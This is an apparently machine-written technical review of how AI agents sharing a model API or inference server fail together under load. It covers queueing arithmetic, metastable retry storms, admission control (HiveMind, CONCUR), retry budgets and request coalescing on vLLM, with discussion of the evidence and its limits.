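# Admission control, shared budgets and failure-domain isolation for AI agents that depend on a shared service

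## How many agents on one service come to fail together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a repeated loop of planning a step, acting through a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from simpler programs built on a language model. Most turns of the loop need something outside the agent, such as a model that a company offers through an API (an interface for programs), an inference server (a machine that runs a model), a pool of prepaid credits or a radio network. A shared service is any such resource that has limited capacity and that several agents depend on at once. Agents on a shared service are prone to correlated failure, which means that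 they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen even if each agent behaves sensibly on its own.

### Fifty agents and ten calls a second

If a service handles 10 calls a second and each agent makes one call every 5 seconds on average, 50 agents will fill it. Delays begin well before the fiftieth agent because some calls arrive in clumps, and those at the back of a clump have to queue.

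The simplest model in queueing theory assumes one server, random arrivals and random service times. In that model, the average time from call to answer is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of calls the service can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. Suppose the service can handle 10 calls a second and each agent makes one call every five seconds. The average time is then 0.2 seconds with 25 agents, 1 second with 45 and 5 seconds with 49. At 50 agents, calls arrive as fast as the service can handle them, and the formula no longer gives a finite time. With 55 agents, 11 calls arrive each second and the queue grows by one call a second. After ten minutes, about 600 calls are queued, and a new call from any agent waits about a minute, even though each agent still calls at the same rate.

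Treating capacity as a fixed number of calls a second is a simplification, because calls to a language model differ greatly in how much work they cause. Coding agents send long inputs and get short outputs. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a preprint on load testing, reports about 355 input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each output token. On one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, replacing chat requests with coding-agent requests raised the median wait for the first token from 343 milliseconds to 11,719 and cut throughput from 13.5 requests a second to 2.4. At those rates, a server that can handle at most 50 chat users could handle about nine coding agents that call equally often.

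### Closed loops and open loops

The queue behind 55 agents grows without end only because the agents in the example call at a steady average rate, whether or not the service has answered their earlier calls. This is open-loop load. *LLMRunner* (2026) defines closed-loop load as a fixed number of users who each send one request, wait for the response, pause for a "think time" and then send the next. An agent that works alone produces closed-loop load, because it needs the result of each step before it can plan the next. Its think time is mostly the time its tools take to run.

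Agents that wait for an answer before calling again limit their own demand. Suppose that each agent pauses for 4.9 seconds after an answer and that an idle service answers in 0.1 seconds, so that the cycle takes 5 seconds as before. With 100 agents, the service still completes 10 calls a second, so each agent gets an answer every 10 seconds and spends 5.1 of those seconds waiting. With 200 agents, the wait is 15.1 seconds. Once the service is full, the wait is about N/C − Z, for N agents, a capacity of C calls a second and a pause of Z seconds. The agents slow down, but the queue can never hold more than N calls.

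The pause varies because tool times depend on the machine's other work and on the load on remote services. *AgentReplay* (2026) points out that a change in tool time affects when the agent's next model request arrives. A slow tool therefore reduces the load on the model server for a while, but when the tool recovers, the delayed agents can send their next requests close together.

Timeouts and retries remove the limit that waiting puts on load. A timeout is the longest a caller will wait, and a retry is a repeated request after a failure. If the 100 agents have a timeout of 4 seconds and the typical answer takes 5.1 seconds, most agents give up and send the call again. The abandoned call stays in the queue unless the service detects that the caller has gone. Once every call times out, the 100 agents send 25 calls a second to a service that can handle 10, and the queue grows by 15 calls each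 second, much as it would under open-loop load. The service stays fully busy, but delivered work, meaning requests whose complete answer reaches the caller in time to be used, drops to zero because every answer arrives after the caller has given up.

Sub-agents have a similar effect, because an agent that splits its task among helpers raises N, and the helpers can all call the service at once. Even without helpers, one user request to a coding agent sets off a long run of model and tool calls, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), a study of agents on a production platform with more than 10,000 graphics processors, mapped these runs as graphs, within and across tasks, to relate their structure to server load. People can also start new tasks without waiting for anyone else's to finish. The load on a real service is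 therefore likely to be closed-loop within each task and open-loop where tasks begin.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can also sustain a metastable failure, which is an overload that continues after its trigger, such as a brief stall or a surge of requests, has ended. It continues because of a sustaining loop, in which the overload creates extra work that maintains it.

Suppose 45 agents use the example service, all with the same pause of 4.9 seconds and the same timeout of 4 seconds. They send about 9 calls a second, and the service keeps up. If the service stalls for two seconds, about 18 calls pile up, none of them times out, and the queue clears. If it stalls for ten seconds, each agent has sent two or three calls by the end, more than 100 calls are waiting, and a new call needs over ten seconds to reach the front, so every call times out. Forty-five agents that each resend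 every 4 seconds produce 11.25 calls a second, which is more than the service can handle, so the queue keeps growing. Even though the stall has ended and the number of agents is the same, the service will not recover until someone clears the queue or the agents send calls less often.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates the same pattern. The server could handle 35 requests per time step, and clients sent 30 new ones and retried any request that went unanswered for 4 steps. A small surge caused a temporary disruption, but after a larger one the backlog grew without bound, even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. The paper attributes such failures to components that each act to restore their own stability but destabilise one another. It makes sense for a client to resend a request that may have been lost, and for a server to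 work through its queue in order, but together these behaviours waste capacity on requests the server has already served.

In their analysis, either the clients or the server can break the loop. Clients can use exponential backoff, waiting longer before each further retry, or the server can keep retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first. Capping the number of retries per request does not remove the danger on its own. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also object to treating every metastable failure as an overload. At a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept oscillating instead. The plain definition above covers the retry cases, which matter most for agents on a busy model server.

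### Three sources of correlated failure

In the examples so far, the agents fail because they compete for capacity. This is common overload, and it depends on the number of agents and how much each one requests.

A fault in a shared component can bring down all the agents that depend on it, regardless of their number or load. OpenAI attributed errors on 10 June 2025 to an operating-system update on its rented GPU servers, and a problem on 3 February 2026 to a configuration change, according to InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026), a Greek trade report.

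The least obvious source of joint failure is that agents sharing a model or an input may make the same choice at the same moment, such as all moving to the server that looks idle. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested people and language models in coordination games. The models chose more alike than people did, even when nothing rewarded agreement. They did far better than people when the aim was to pick the same action, and far worse when the aim was to pick different ones. Spreading requests over several servers also requires agents to choose differently, so the result is directly relevant to shared services, although the experiment did not involve servers.

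Using a mix of models may not prevent agents from failing together. Knight and Leveson had programmers write independent versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition of that experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions and again found substantial common failure. Different models often share training data, architecture and training methods, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes, so they may make the same mistakes.

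The evidence conflicts on whether using models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation among models from the same company and among larger models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, high capability predicted correlated failure but a shared provider did not. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. Both results suggest that better models will not make agents more varied. Neither study measured load on a shared service, so it is an inference that agents that make similar errors will also act at similar times.

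These sources of failure also contribute to one another. A faulty component causes retries, which can overload the components that still work. Agents that make similar decisions can overload one server while another sits idle.

### The record of outages

Outages of language-model services are common enough for this dependence to matter. Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects problem reports from users, analysed 3.72 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). It counted a "high-signal disruption day" for each day on which reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median over the whole period, so a date on which two services crossed their thresholds counts twice. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of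 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

The rise from six to 51 probably overstates the decline in reliability. According to InfoCom, Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, and its median daily count rose from 285 in July 2025 to 2,830 in March 2026. Because the threshold is based on the median for the whole period, growth in users could push many of Claude's days over it even if each user met failures no more often than before.

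Nor do the reports show that agents caused any of the outages. A failed prompt or a stalled task can come from the application, from the provider's routing and rate limits, from a cloud company or from the network in between, as ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla* (2026) explains, and users cannot see which. They are not always right about what has failed, either. In an incident on 1 December 2026 that affected only OpenAI's usage dashboards and usage-reporting interface, more than 80 percent of the Downdetector reports were about ChatGPT, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*

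The providers' status pages give later figures that do not depend on the number of complaints. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected them on 4 September 2026. Over the preceding 90 days, ChatGPT had been available 99.64 percent of the time and claude.ai 99.4 percent, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Agents mostly use the APIs, for which OpenAI reported 99.94 percent availability, or a little over an hour of downtime, and Anthropic 99.5 percent, or nearly 11 hours. Anthropic's figure had improved since the spring, when Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API at about 99.05 percent for the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. These percentages are averages, and an agent tied to one model may have had more or less downtime.

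On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents within a few hours of each other. Many reports blamed a shared Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Microsoft's published history. IBTimes Australia's October article *Is ChatGPT Down?* cites a USA Today report that OpenAI later attributed its outage to a routing error. It is not publicly known whether the three outages had a common cause.

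### Which control acts on which source

Four families of controls recur in the cases that follow, and each has a source of failure against which it works best.

| Control | What it does | Main source it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Admission control | Decides which requests may enter a service now, and delays or refuses the others | Common overload |
| Budgets | A shared budget sets one limit on tokens, money or requests for a whole group of agents; a retry budget caps repeated requests, usually as a share of first attempts | Common overload, including the part that retries and sub-agents add |
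| Feedback damping | Makes agents respond less strongly, less often or less alike to a common signal | Common decisions |
| Isolation | Divides agents and components into separate failure domains, so that one fault brings down only the agents in its own domain | Common faulty component |

Admission control cannot repair a broken component, so the requests it admits will still fail. A retry budget cannot repair one either, but it can keep the fault from causing an overload. Isolation confines both faults and overloads, but it loses some efficiency. If the service with 45 agents is split in two, each part with half the agents and half the capacity, the simple queueing formula gives an average response time of 2 seconds instead of 1, because neither part can use the other's idle time. Separate servers also do little to prevent agents from making the same decision if the agents on all of them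 run the same model and react to the same signal.

Who can apply a control also matters. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and open networks that nobody governs as a whole. A company can set a budget for its own agents, but only the provider of a model API can limit the combined demand of its other customers.

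## Admission control for eleven coding agents on one API key

*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small case of agents failing together. On 15 April 2026, the researchers ran 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write proof-of-concept scripts for security findings. The agents shared one API key, which identifies a customer to the provider, and one network proxy, which forwards requests to the API. Eight agents finished. Two failed when their connections were reset, and one failed on an HTTP 502 error, which means an intermediate server got no valid reply from the server behind it. The three failures wasted some 15 minutes and about 135,000 tokens, or about 45,000 per failed agent.

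Agyemang and colleagues believe that eight of the 11 agents avoided failure because their calls happened to be spread out, and that starting the agents 5 seconds apart would have prevented the three failures. They report no run with staggered starts, so the benefit of staggering is a guess. The cause of the failures is also uncertain, because none of the three errors was an HTTP 429, the code an API returns when a caller exceeds its rate limit, and the shared network proxy may have dropped the connections.

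Their remedy, HiveMind, is another proxy, which runs on the user's machine between the agents and the provider. The agents only need a new address for their calls. HiveMind controls when each call goes out, but it cannot raise the provider's limits.

### What happens to a call inside the proxy

HiveMind's admission control starts with a gate that admits a new call only while the number in progress is below a maximum, m. Otherwise, the call waits for one in progress to end. A streamed call counts as in progress until the last piece of its answer arrives. By default, m can rise to 5 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 2 for Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer.

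A separate component tracks calls per minute. Many providers report the caller's remaining allowance in the headers of each response, and HiveMind pauses the agents when the allowance is nearly gone. The first calls go out before any headers arrive, and some services send none, so HiveMind also keeps its own record of calls from the past minute. Once the record holds as many calls as the limit allows, the next call waits until the oldest is a minute old. For Anthropic, HiveMind assumes limits of 50 requests and 80,000 tokens a minute unless the user sets others.

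The maximum m changes with the state of the service. It follows a rule called additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD), which computers on the internet use to share a congested link:

- If the average recent latency is at or below a target, m becomes min(m_max, m + α).
- If the average is above the target, or a call fails, m becomes max(m_min, β × m).

Both α and β are 0.5 by default. Suppose m starts at a ceiling of 10. One error cuts it to 5, and a second cuts it to 2.5. If latency then stays under the target, m rises by 0.5 at each update and returns to 10 after 15 updates. Halving m takes load off a struggling service at once, and raising it in small steps finds spare capacity without overshooting far.

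Latency is a rough signal of load for a language model, because a long answer takes more time than a short one even on an idle server. Agyemang and colleagues give a typical latency range of 500 to 5,000 milliseconds and set the target for Anthropic at 3,000. A series of long answers could therefore halve m even when nothing is wrong.

For longer faults, HiveMind has a circuit breaker with three states. While the breaker is closed, calls pass normally. It opens if at least half of the last 20 requests failed, and HiveMind then immediately answers every call with an HTTP 503 (service unavailable) and a suggested waiting time. After 10 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. It closes if that call succeeds and reopens if it fails. The breaker protects the service more than the agents, because an agent that cannot handle a 503 fails immediately.

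A priority queue orders waiting tasks by four levels, from critical to low. Within a level, the task estimated to use the fewest tokens goes first, and ties go in order of arrival. A task cannot start until any task it depends on has finished. HiveMind also stops any agent that reaches its token ceiling.

Finally, HiveMind retries failed calls on the agents' behalf. If the provider returns a 429, a 502 or another error on a list of temporary faults, or if the connection breaks, HiveMind waits and sends the call again. For the agent, the call just takes longer. The wait before retry k, counting from zero, is min(d_max, d × 2^k + r), where r is a random delay of up to d. With d at 1 second, the first three waits last 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 seconds. If the provider specifies a waiting time, HiveMind uses that instead. Each retry goes back through the gate, so a group of refused calls cannot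 all return at once.

### Seven scenarios and an ablation

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind against a mock server, a program that imitates a provider's API, including its rate limit, delays and errors. The agents were also programs, each of which made a fixed series of calls and failed permanently at the first error it could not recover from.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Injected errors, share of calls | Agents failed without HiveMind | Agents failed with HiveMind |
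|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with latency spikes | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |

Without HiveMind, no agents failed when 5 ran together, but all of them failed when 10 did. Under a limit of 50 requests a minute, five agents can make ten calls each in the first minute, but ten agents can make only five each. An agent whose request exceeds the limit gets a 429 error and fails.

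The researchers then repeated the 11-agent scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off, a procedure known as an ablation.

| Parts in use | Agents failed, of 11 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| All except the gate | 0 | 0% |
| All except rate-limit tracking | 0 | 0% |
| All except AIMD and the circuit breaker | 1 | 9.1% |
| All except retry | 7 | 63.6% |
| Gate only | 9 | 81.8% |

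Nine agents failed with the gate alone, compared with eight with no proxy, although the gate had been expected to be enough on its own. All the mechanisms except retry combined saved only one agent.

The gate did so little because it limited how many calls ran at once, while the server limited how many arrived per minute. The number of calls per minute under a given cap depends on how long each call takes. If each takes one second, running five at once produces 300 calls a minute, five times the limit of 60, and even running one at a time uses the whole allowance. A cap of five would keep to 60 a minute only if each call took at least 5 seconds.

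A gate also can't prevent the injected errors, which the mock server returned at random to 13 percent of calls in this scenario, regardless of how many were in progress. An agent that makes seven calls and fails at the first error has a 0.87^7, or 38 percent, chance of finishing. Four of the 11 agents, or 36 percent, finished when retry was off, so random errors alone could account for most of the failures. Retry helps with both kinds of failure, since a repeated call will probably avoid a random error and a refused call can succeed once the minute has passed.

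The ablation therefore ranks the parts for only one mixture of faults. The researchers did not repeat it in the scenarios without injected errors, where rate-limit tracking may matter more. They also did not test what the priority queue and the token ceilings contribute.

### How much the numbers can bear

With 11 agents, each failed agent adds 9 percentage points to the failure rate, and Agyemang and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. In the 11-agent scenario, they report 18 percent failure for the complete system in the main comparison and none in the ablation, a difference of two agents. The project's page on the Python Package Index, PyPI's *HiveMind*, also lists zero failures for this scenario, and zero for the first ten-agent scenario, where the paper reports 10 percent. The loss of a single agent without AIMD and the circuit breaker is therefore no evidence that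 these parts help.

The effect of retry is harder to explain by chance. If seven failures were distributed at random among 22 agents in two equal groups, all seven would be in the group without retry about once in 500 times.

Agyemang and colleagues say the remaining failures in the two scenarios with injected errors happened because some errors outlasted the retries. If errors are independent and hit 13 percent of calls, a first attempt and three retries will all fail about once in 3,500 calls. Their explanation works only if HiveMind retries very few times, or if rate-limit refusals use up some of the retries. It does not explain the 10 percent failure rates in the scenarios with 10 and 20 agents and no injected errors.

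The trials with real models did not reproduce the problem. Ten agents made three calls each to a small Qwen model on two kinds of local server, and all of them finished with and without HiveMind, because local servers queue calls instead of refusing them. The proxy added little delay in these trials, under 3 milliseconds per request. In an earlier trial, one agent failed after a "server disconnected" error that was missing from the list of temporary faults, which suggests that central retry helps only with faults on that list.

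HiveMind also takes longer to finish a run. Fifty agents making ten calls each need 500 calls, which take about ten minutes at 50 calls a minute. The uncoordinated agents stop sooner because they fail. Agyemang and colleagues argue that HiveMind is still faster when measured by completed work, which is true wherever the uncoordinated agents complete nothing.

### Limits on a commercial API

The mock server allowed 20 to 60 requests a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of at least 1,000 requests a minute for each current model on its lowest standard tier, although new customers may start with less. Eleven agents that each make one call every five seconds send 132 requests a minute, far below that limit.

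Tokens are more likely to run out. Anthropic sets separate limits on input and output tokens, as well as ramp limits on how fast a customer's token use may grow. A burst within a few seconds can trigger a 429 even when the customer is below every per-minute limit. Anthropic advises customers to start bulk jobs slowly and spread requests evenly, which gives some support for staggering the 11 agents.

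*Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a throttle that counts only requests. The mock API allowed 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second. With 400-token prompts, the token limit allowed only 30 requests a second, so a throttle set to 60 requests a second never took effect. The API refused 41.1 percent of calls with the throttle and 41.3 percent with plain retries.

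Their own gate counts an estimated number of tokens for each call in advance and corrects the count when the provider reports the actual use. It cut refusals to 6.1 percent. When answers varied in length, refusals were 39 percent with estimates alone and 6 percent with the correction. HiveMind also counts tokens, but its evaluation did not test this because its mock server limited only requests.

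### Agents that retry on their own

HiveMind's evaluation uses agents that do not retry as its baseline, but current coding agents do retry. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code retries calls up to ten times after temporary failures, with exponential backoff. It does not always retry when a response breaks off partway, since a repeated request could run the same tool calls twice. The version that Agyemang and colleagues used in April may have behaved differently, but the reported failure rates of 73 to 100 percent probably overstate how often such agents fail today.

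Agyemang and colleagues argue that letting each agent retry separately is dangerous because ten agents refused at the same moment may all retry at the same moment, but they did not test this. In a Stanford course project, *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De made a comparison using real calls to an OpenAI model. They ran 30 sessions of 11 calls each, with limits imposed by their own proxy. The calls in each session were, in order, a plan, five parallel analyses, a step to combine them, three parallel reviews and a final version.

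When requests were the scarce resource, sessions that backed off independently hit the request limit 1,798 times, compared with about 300 times with a central queue. Completion times differed much less. Across four scenarios, independent backoff took on average between 7 percent less and 21 percent more time than a central queue that served calls in order of arrival. The queue did worse when sessions started in bursts under a tight request limit, because calls from many sessions piled up behind one another.

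Independent retries could do more harm on a provider's own endpoint than in the Stanford experiment, where the students' limiter refused the requests. Kosorin and colleagues note that major providers count refused requests against the per-minute limit.

### Who is made to wait

Under HiveMind's rules, a large task waits behind every smaller task of the same priority level, including tasks that arrive later. Users set the level at submission, and the system does not raise it as the task waits. If small tasks keep arriving, a large one may never start, a problem known as starvation. None of the seven scenarios measures starvation.

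Without priorities, a service favours the customers with the most calls in progress. Kosorin and colleagues gave their most important customers 4 simultaneous workflows each and their least important 16. With plain retries, the least important class received about four times as much service as the most important. Their gate assigns each class a weighted share of the limit, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the gate, the top class completed 21.3 requests a second, the middle class 18.5 and the bottom class 11.8. The top class's 95th-percentile latency fell from 3,506 to 415 milliseconds. Total throughput dropped by about 10 percent, and calls in the bottom class typically took longer. Since every class keeps a share, a backlog in the top class cannot starve the bottom class.

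Yalcinkaya and colleagues prioritized sessions with the fewest outstanding calls, so that the last of five parallel analyses did not hold up the rest of its session. This cut the average completion time by 34 to 35 percent when requests were scarce and by 18 to 22 percent when tokens were scarce. The slowest sessions gained much less. When requests were scarce and sessions started at regular intervals, the 95th-percentile completion time was 828 seconds, compared with 831 seconds under first-come, first-served scheduling.

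They also ran 200 sessions under OpenAI's actual limits of 5,000 requests and 2 million tokens a minute. Priority cut the average time by 15 percent when sessions came in bursts and by 9 percent when one started every 0.1 seconds. When one started every 0.25 seconds, the queue was too short for its order to matter, and priority was slightly slower.

Raising the priority of tasks that have waited a long time is a common protection against starvation. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) simulated this with three queues, for user messages, sub-agents and background work. In a scenario with 280 agent turns, 274 counted as starved when they ran in order of arrival, 220 under fixed priorities and none under AgentRM. But 269 turns still waited more than 30 seconds under AgentRM, compared with 238 under fixed priorities. AgentRM also cleared stuck turns, half of which were assumed to recover, so the improvement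 did not come from the queue alone.

### Admission when memory is scarce

A limit on concurrency is more useful when concurrency itself causes the problem. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied batches of agents on the researchers' own Nvidia H100 servers, with no per-minute limit. The scarce resource was the key-value cache, the memory where a server stores its calculations for text it has already processed. Each agent's share of the cache grows as its conversation lengthens. When the cache is full, the server discards the entries unused for longest, which often belong to agents waiting for a tool. Once the tool finishes, the server has to process the agent's whole history again. In one run, this reprocessing took 49.1 percent of the total time.

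CONCUR applies AIMD to the number of active agents. It adds two agents when less than 20 percent of the cache is in use, and halves the number when usage exceeds 50 percent and fewer than 20 percent of cache lookups succeed. Paused agents keep their state and wait between steps. Across six configurations with two models, batches finished 1.2 to 4.09 times as fast as without CONCUR.

A fixed cap on simultaneous requests, which is closer to HiveMind's gate, ran between 0.72 and 2.03 times as fast as no cap. Chen and colleagues explain that such a cap ignores how much cache each agent has built up, and may delay an agent's next request until the server has discarded that agent's cache entries.

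AIMD made a large difference on real hardware, whereas the HiveMind ablation could not detect one. Its effect also depended heavily on its settings. In Chen and colleagues' test, a run took 1,480 seconds with no admission control and 362 seconds with AIMD when the threshold for adding agents was 20 percent of the cache. When they lowered the threshold to 10 percent, the run took 2,894 seconds.

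## Retry budgets and request coalescing on an overloaded language-model server

Retries saved most of the agents in HiveMind's ablation, because a repeated call would probably succeed. But when calls fail because the server is overloaded, each retry adds to the overload. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured this effect on vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on a server. They tested three open models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), each on one Nvidia H100 GPU. All requests went through a proxy that could refuse, delay or merge them.

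A call here is one application request, which the client may need several attempts to complete. An execution is the work vLLM does for one attempt. If an attempt times out and the client retries, the server can therefore be running two or more executions for the same call at once.

### A surge of 107 seconds

Zhang and Wang first measured each model's capacity by raising the call rate until vLLM's queue began to grow. When Qwen2.5 received 3.388 calls a second, the queue grew by 0.605 calls a second, so the model's capacity was about 2.78 calls a second.

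In each run, calls arrived open-loop at 0.6 times capacity for 120 seconds, then at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds (the pulse), then at 0.6 times capacity again for 720 seconds. The client gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds, waited between 0.25 and 3 seconds, and sent the same prompt again, up to three times.

During the pulse, the queue grows by 1.7 seconds of work every second. After 107 seconds it holds about 182 seconds of work (1.7 × 107), so a call that joins it then cannot finish within its 120-second limit. At the base rate, new calls use 60 percent of capacity, and the remaining 40 percent clears the backlog in 455 seconds (182/0.4). But if every call times out and uses all four attempts, the load is 2.4 times capacity (4 × 0.6) and the queue keeps growing.

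Zhang and Wang counted a call as delivered if its complete answer arrived within 840 seconds, even on a later attempt. They counted service as recovered once the server answered at least 98 percent of new calls within 120 seconds for two minutes in a row, with almost nothing left in the queue. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 over three runs. Cancellation means vLLM aborts an execution when its client disconnects.

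| Retries | Cancellation | Calls delivered, of those sent after the pulse | Recovery time after the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 480–540 seconds |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 360 seconds |
| On | Off | 0% | No recovery |
| On | On | 13–15% | No recovery |

Without retries, the losses are close to the level calculated from the backlog. A call fails if it arrives while the queue holds more than 120 seconds of work. The server needs about 155 of the 720 seconds after the pulse, or about a fifth, to reduce the backlog from 182 seconds of work to 120.

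With retries and no cancellation, the server completed executions at 95 to 98 percent of its capacity, but none finished in time for the calls sent after the pulse. Each call late in the run created four executions.

The other two models behaved the same way. Both recovered with retries off, and neither delivered any later calls with retries on and cancellation off. With retries and cancellation both on, no run recovered on any of the three models, and these two delivered 28 to 38 percent of later calls, which put the overall range at 13 to 38 percent.

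A smaller pulse did less damage. At 1.5 times capacity, it left about 54 seconds of work, well within the timeout, and all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity, it left about 107 seconds of work, and Qwen2.5 failed to recover while the other two models did. Zhang and Wang ran each of these cases only once, so the exact pulse size at which recovery fails is uncertain.

### Why cancellation did not restore service

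While clients kept retrying, vLLM completed executions at less than 1 percent of its capacity, even though cancellation should free the server from work that nobody is waiting for. In the traced runs, every abort reached vLLM within half a second of the client leaving.

The likely reason is that the server takes the oldest attempts first. Attempts arrive at about 2.4 times capacity, and cancellation removes any that have waited 120 seconds, so the queue settles at a length where the attempts at the front are almost that old. The server then starts work on an attempt just before the client aborts it. The client sends the call again, and it goes to the back of the queue for another two minutes.

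The Qwen2.5 traces fit this account. A typical retry that reached the GPU started 0.22 to 0.47 seconds before its deadline, while a complete answer took about 4.5 seconds even when the server was far from overload. Zhang and Wang did not vary the timing separately, so they say only that it is consistent with such a loop.

Before a model can produce output, it has to process the prompt, a stage known as prefill. Most of this computation was wasted, as 79 to 85 percent of the prompt tokens vLLM computed were for executions it later aborted. vLLM could not stop some of this work because it sends work to the GPU in steps, and a step runs to its end once issued. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per step, 52 to 55 percent of the aborted executions' tokens were in steps already on the GPU when the abort came. Lowering the limit to 2,048 tokens cut that share to about a quarter and raised delivery from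 13–16 percent to 22–24 percent, but service still did not recover.

Retries also did not benefit from the work done for earlier attempts. vLLM can reuse its calculations for the start of a prompt if they are still in memory, but each retry reused only those for the 2,000 tokens that all the test prompts had in common.

An operator could easily miss the waste because vLLM's standard counter records a prompt only when its first output token appears, which leaves out prompts aborted before then. On Qwen2.5, those aborted prompts accounted for between a third and half of all prompt tokens computed. An autoscaler that relied on this counter would have underestimated the load.

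### A budget for retries

Following guidance from Google's reliability engineers, Zhang and Wang gave their proxy a retry budget of 10 percent of the first attempts in the past 60 seconds. At Qwen2.5's base rate, about 100 first attempts arrived each minute, so the proxy allowed about 10 retries. It rejected further retries with an HTTP 429 error and an estimate of how long the client should wait, a form of backpressure. The client gave up if that estimate exceeded 120 seconds.

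At the base rate, the budget limits the load to 1.1 × 0.6, or 0.66 times capacity. A 10 percent budget keeps the load below capacity as long as new calls need less than about 91 percent of capacity. Without a budget, if every call can make four attempts, retries can sustain an overload once new calls need more than 25 percent of capacity.

The budget restored service on all three models. On Qwen2.5 it refused 93 to 95 percent of retries. Of the calls sent at least two minutes after the pulse, the server answered 78 to 82 percent within 120 seconds and a few more after that. The budget did not help the calls sent during the pulse. The server delivered 51 to 54 percent of them, about as many as with no control, because most of the calls that had timed out could not be retried.

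Cancellation became useful once the budget was in place. In a separate set of runs, adding cancellation raised the share of later calls answered within 120 seconds from 82 to 99 percent, probably because abandoned executions no longer held up the queue.

*RetryGuard* (2025), a study of retries in cloud applications, also found that budgets reduced retries more than two common alternatives, exponential backoff and jitter (random variation in waiting times). Both alternatives spread retries over time but still let many through while the overload lasted. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model does recover with exponential backoff, but in that model the surge ends and the waits can grow until the backlog clears, whereas the *RetryGuard* comparison covers a prolonged overload. In that comparison, cutting the budget from 25 to 10 percent lowered retry volume and latency further, but some useless retries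 remained. *RetryGuard* proposes switching retries off entirely during a long overload, except for brief probes.

A budget can also adapt to the state of the service. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a service sends an overload signal when its queue passes 80 percent of capacity or its processor use passes 90 percent, and its callers immediately cut their retry budgets. The scheme needs five settings instead of one, and callers and services have to keep the signal consistent whenever either side changes its software. The paper concedes that this may not be worth the trouble for a team that already has a fixed budget.

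### Attaching a retry to work in progress

Request coalescing lets a client retry a call without making the server start the work over. When a retry arrives, Zhang and Wang's proxy checks whether the same call is already running or queued. If it is, the proxy attaches the retry to that execution, and the client receives the output from the beginning.

Suppose a call needs 180 seconds to get through the queue and receive its answer. The first attempt times out after 120 seconds. The retry attaches to the same execution and gets the answer about a minute later. The call creates only one execution, so the load on the server stays at 0.6 times capacity and the backlog drains as if nobody had retried.

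With cancellation off, coalescing restored service on all three models and delivered every call sent during or after the pulse. On Qwen2.5, nearly half of the pulse's calls took longer than 120 seconds. Of the calls sent after the pulse, 83 to 90 percent finished within 120 seconds.

Coalescing failed when vLLM cancelled abandoned executions immediately, because the original execution no longer existed by the time the retry arrived. In each of two runs, the proxy attached no retries, vLLM aborted more than 6,000 executions, and service did not recover.

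Having the proxy wait 10 seconds before cancelling solved the problem, because the client always retried within 3 seconds. The proxy attached 99.6 percent of retries and delivered every call from the pulse onward, though some arrived late. It never cancelled anything in these runs, so they did not test how well the delay works when clients leave for good. A client that waited more than 10 seconds to retry would return too late to attach.

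Coalescing depends on recognising that two attempts belong to the same call. Zhang and Wang found that a current version of OpenAI's Python library numbers each retry but sends no identifier for the call, so the application has to add one. If several proxies share the traffic, a retry must also reach the proxy that handled the earlier attempt, or the proxies must share their records.

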